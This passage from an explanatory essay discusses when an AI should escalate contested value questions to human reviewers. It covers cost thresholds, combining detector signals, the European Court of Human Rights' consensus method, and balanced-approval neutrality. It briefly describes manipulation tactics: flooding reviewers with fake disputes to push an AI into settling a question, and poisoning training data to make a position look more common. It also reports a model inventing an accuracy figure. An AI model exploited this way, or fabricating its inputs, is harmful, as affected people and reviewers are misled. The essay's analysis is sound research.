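A third of flagged questions are contested (90 / 270), compared with about 1.4% of unflagged ones (10 / 730). With a cut-off of one in six, the AI should escalate the flagged questions and settle the others. If a needless review counts as a loss of 1 unit and settling a contested question as a loss of 5, the total loss under this policy is 180 + 10 × 5 = 230 units. It would be 500 if the AI settled everything and 900 if it escalated everything.

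The developer doesn't need to know precisely how much worse a miss is than a needless review, because following this detector is the best policy whenever a miss is between 2 and 72 times as bad. The share of questions that are contested matters more. If it were only 2%, a flagged question would be contested about 8% of the time, and the AI should settle it if a miss is five times as bad as a needless review. A detector that works well on political questions could therefore be useless in a chatbot that people mostly ask about etiquette, where fewer questions are contested.

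*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a slightly different cut-off. It counts the burden of every review, needed or not, so if a miss is five times as bad as a review, the AI escalates when its chance of being wrong exceeds one in five. The two versions agree if M is the harm of a miss minus the burden of the review that would have prevented it.

### Who sets the costs

The five-to-one ratio is itself a value judgment. The developer pays for the reviews, while other people bear most of the harm from a miss, so a developer who chooses the ratio alone has a reason to set it too low. The ratio should also vary with the stakes. A miss about white lies in a chatbot's advice probably does little harm. For software that ranks transplant patients, a developer might set the ratio at a hundred to one, and then the AI should escalate the question about criminal records even if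 the detector hasn't flagged it.

The burden of a review also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models AI agents that share one person's attention, so each answer delays every other task waiting for that person. If a backlog tripled R in the worked example, the cut-off would rise to 3/8, and a flagged question would no longer qualify. But a long queue doesn't make a question less contested, so an AI that can't get a review should withhold its verdict. Otherwise, anyone who wanted it to settle a question could flood the reviewers with fake disputes about other things. The paper also recommends letting agents withdraw questions they have since resolved themselves. This makes sense when an agent was missing a fact, but on a contested value question it would defeat the purpose of asking.

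### Models that choose when to escalate

Developers could let the model decide entirely for itself when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this by having eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating. The prompt usually stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was on such cases. The stated accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano, so the smaller model escalated far more readily. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold, and models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

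Telling GPT-5-mini the costs and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. Training on worked calculations brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to nearly 100%. But when the prompt no longer stated the accuracy, Qwen3.5-9B made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. A model can evidently learn the threshold calculation, but it still needs a reliable probability as input.

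DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested six models on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of these, which the researchers regard as an appropriate response to uncertainty. But the models might equally be escalating anything that resembles a moral dilemma. We can't tell which from the overall rates, because they combine crashes that divide people with crashes where nearly everyone would make the same choice.

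### When several signals agree

Combining signals is easiest with odds. In the worked example, the odds that a question is contested start at 1 to 9. A flag is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely for a contested question as for any other, so it raises the odds to 4.5 to 9, a probability of one in three. If a second detector of the same quality also flags the question, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the odds rise by another factor of 4.5 and the probability becomes 69%.

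If the second detector always copies the first, its flag leaves the probability at one in three. If it copies the first on a random half of the questions and works independently on the rest, two flags raise the probability to 44%.

Most of the automatic signals partly duplicate one another. Wikipedia's list of controversial issues reflects edit wars, and researchers have trained classifiers on that list. Language models learn from Wikipedia, social media and the news, and a silicon sample comes from the same kind of model. All of these signals may mark abortion as contested only because people have written so much about it.

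Agreement between detectors is more dangerous when neither flags a question than when both do. If two independent detectors both fail to flag a question, the chance that it is contested falls to about 0.2%. If one copies the other half the time, the chance is about 0.8%, so a developer who assumed they were independent would get roughly five times as many misses as expected. The kidney question has no edit war and no hashtag, and a language model may not recognise it as contested. All three may be due to how little people have written about it online, so they may not be three separate reasons to let the AI settle it.

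A random-sample poll is more useful as a second check because it draws on different evidence, at least if the respondents don't have a chatbot answer for them. A developer can measure how dependent two detectors are on each other by checking whether they make mistakes on the same questions.

### Patterns that might separate the disputes

Averaging the signals into one score would lose information. A fierce edit war with a lopsided poll suggests a different kind of dispute from a divided poll with no edit war, even if the average is the same. The table shows the patterns we would expect from three kinds of dispute, based on how each signal works rather than on research findings.

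| Evidence | Reasonable disagreement | Fringe dissent | Manufactured controversy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-sample poll | Large groups on both sides, or a small group with much at stake | A few per cent dissent, and fewer after checks for insincere answers | Lopsided at first, more even if the campaign persuades people |
| Annotators | Lasting differences, which NUTMEG can detect if they follow group lines | Scattered dissenters | Blocs of accounts that never waver |
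| Edits and retweets | High for famous questions, near zero for obscure ones | High if a few people are persistent | High, often after a sudden rise |
| Simulated opinion | Divided if the question is famous, otherwise too uniform | Dissenters often missing, one of the failures behind the respondent coverage gap | Divided if the model learned from the campaign's texts |
| Reasons people give | Each side finds the other's best case competent | The best case fails on facts or logic | Many depend on the same false claim, or come from invented people |
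| Answers after deliberation | Much of the division survives | Dissent stays small or shrinks | Division shrinks once people know the facts and the sponsor |

Two of these columns are easy to confuse. White abolitionists in 1840 would have matched the fringe column on almost every row except the one about reasons. A small religious community would match it too, unless the developer polled the community separately. A single question can also involve more than one kind of dispute, as compulsory vaccination does. Evidence about how a dispute arose, such as the massive lobbying in Miller's condition on process, can help identify the manufactured part.

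The table is more useful for choosing what to check next than for reaching a verdict. If online conflict is high and the poll is lopsided, the developer should look for fake accounts. If online conflict is low and the poll is divided, the AI should escalate.

### How a human rights court uses consensus

The European Court of Human Rights has for decades had to turn a measure of disagreement into a decision. It rules on whether European states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. On sensitive moral questions, it gives each state some room to reach its own answer, which lawyers call the margin of appreciation. To decide how much room to give, the judges look at whether most member states' laws agree. They usually give less room when there is a consensus and more when there isn't. This resembles an AI that settles questions on which people agree and leaves the rest for people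 to decide.

*A, B and C v Ireland* concerned three women who had travelled from Ireland to England for abortions because Irish law allowed abortion only when the woman's life was at risk. The European Court of Human Rights (2010) found a consensus for broader access among a substantial majority of member states. The first woman could have had an abortion on grounds of health and well-being in about 40 of them, and some 30 allowed abortion on request. Counting each state as one voter, contention was about 0.25 for abortion on those grounds and 0.46 for abortion on request, so the measure depended on the exact question even though the court found a consensus.

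The Court still deferred to Ireland, by eleven votes to six. The majority reasoned that Ireland was free to decide when life begins because European states had reached no consensus on the question. It held that this freedom extended to how Ireland balanced the rights of the foetus against those of the woman, since the two were connected. The majority also gave weight to women's right to travel abroad for an abortion and to the "profound moral views" of the Irish people.

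The judges who wrote separately disagreed about what the European consensus covered. Judge Finlay Geoghegan, who voted with the majority, argued that the consensus was irrelevant, because parliaments pass similar laws for many reasons and nobody had shown that other states were weighing a comparable public interest in protecting the unborn. Six dissenting judges replied that the Court didn't need to know when life begins, because most of Europe had already decided that a woman's health and well-being could outweigh the foetus's claims. They considered it a dangerous departure to let one country's moral views override a European consensus. I find the dissenters more persuasive on which question was before the Court, but Finlay Geoghegan's warning applies to any measure that counts answers without the reasons behind them.

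The evidence for Ireland's moral views was weak. In *A, B & C v Ireland, Decision of 17 December 2010*, Fiona de Londras and Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou object that the Court let a domestic consensus, inferred crudely from referendums, override a European one. In 1983 about 67% of Irish voters had backed constitutional protection for the unborn. In 1992 and 2002 voters rejected proposals to tighten the law, the second time by 50.4% to 49.6%. The Court acknowledged that no referendum had asked them whether to relax it. The women had also cited opinion polls, but the judges dismissed these as too limited to show a change since 1983. A good poll on the actual question would have been better evidence than a 27-year-old vote on a different one. In 2018, 66% of Irish voters removed the constitutional ban, although this doesn't prove what they thought in 2010.

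Critics of the consensus method, summarised by de Londras and Dzehtsiarou, complain that the judges identify consensus without rigour and have too much freedom in deciding what counts. In *A Quantitative Textual Approach of the European Consensus Method of Interpretation*, Slapin (2020) found that the Court uses the method more in cases involving certain states, most notably the United Kingdom. Another objection, one of principle, is that human rights are supposed to protect minorities, so counting what majorities have enacted is an odd way to define those rights. The same objection applies to an AI that settles a value question whenever most people agree on the answer.

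Still, the Court did two things that a developer could copy. It published its count and its reasons, including the dissents, so outsiders could see where the argument was weak. It also ruled unanimously for the third woman, who had a rare cancer and feared that pregnancy endangered her life, because Ireland had no workable procedure for establishing whether she qualified for an abortion. Leaving a question to others does little for the people affected if nobody has set up a way to answer it, as when an AI escalates questions to an inbox that nobody monitors.

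### Judging the answer instead of the question

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes judging an AI's answer by how people on opposing sides receive it. Researchers would ask people on each side whether the answer fairly represents their view, among others. Of the answers that all sides approve of equally, the best is the one with the highest approval, which Stray calls maximum equal approval.

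*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a procedure. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1.

1. Discard any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
2. From those, choose the answer with the smallest difference between s₁ and s₂.

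Suppose two sides give three answers scores of 0.74 and 0.48, 0.68 and 0.69, and 0.50 and 0.50. Step 1 removes the third answer, even though its scores are equal, because both sides prefer the second. Step 2 then picks the second because the gap between its scores is 0.01, compared with 0.26 for the first. Like Polis's group-informed consensus, this procedure prevents a large group from simply outvoting a small one, but here the sides only have to approve of the same answer and can still disagree about the issue.

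The researchers tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues with 7,434 participants, who stated their own position on an issue and then rated an AI's reply to a real Reddit question. The first two pairs of scores above are real average approval ratings, with conservatives' first, for replies by GPT 5.4. One set of replies argued the conservative side, and the other gave each side a paragraph. The balanced replies won under the two-step procedure on 60% of the issues. On every issue, some type of reply scored above 0.60 with both sides.

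That is encouraging, but 0.60 is modest. On this scale, 0.50 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response", and 0.75 means agreeing. Approval also fell when people got a balanced reply instead of one that took their side, by under 10% on average but by 26% for conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues suggest that this drop could measure how controversial an issue is, which would make it another signal to test.

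Their method still has a classification problem, because somebody has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray wants to include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, out of equal respect for the people rather than for their ideas. One rule the researchers consider would guarantee representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. With five sides, the threshold is 20%. A religious community that makes up 2% of the country would be guaranteed representation only if there were at least fifty sides, and Stray thinks three to five may be the practical limit. He also warns that someone could poison a model's training data to make a position look more common than it is.

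If apologists for slavery did count as a side, equal approval would give them as much influence over the answer as everyone else combined. The study can't show how balanced replies would fare on such a question, because all 20 of its issues were contested. Its findings also apply to answers rather than actions. A chatbot can describe both views on whether a criminal record should matter in transplant decisions, but software that ranks patients has to put one patient first.

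### What a proper test would need

Whichever detector a developer chooses, someone has to test it on questions whose status is already known. These questions first need labels that distinguish between reasonable disagreement, fringe dissent, manufactured controversy and no dispute. If the only label were "controversial", a detector would score well for treating Holocaust denial like abortion. Each label should apply to an exact question, population and date, and questions that mix facts and values should have a separate label for each part.

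The test also needs settled questions as controls, which DebateQA and No-Consensus lack, and obscure contested questions like the one about kidneys. Some questions should be new, so that a model can't have read about them in training.

The hardest requirement is getting labels that people with opposing views can agree on. Supporters of each answer, including people the decision affects, could grade the best case for the other side. If the graders can't agree on whether a dispute is reasonable, the researchers should record the disagreement and score those questions separately, because forcing a label would build one side's view into the test.

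Researchers should then score detectors by the total penalty for their mistakes, not by accuracy. In the worked example, the detector classifies 810 of 1,000 questions correctly and a program that never flags anything classifies 900 correctly, but the detector's mistakes carry a penalty of 230 units and the program's carry 500. The test set also has to be large. If a detector catches 90 of 100 contested questions, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so measuring famous and obscure questions of each kind separately at that precision would take about 800 questions.

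Existing datasets meet some of these requirements. MoralChoice and IssueBench have controls, but they don't label the kind of dispute. The dataset from Stray's study has no controls, but it records which side each participant was on, so its recruiting method could supply graders from different sides. It is unclear whether anyone has built a dataset that meets all the requirements.
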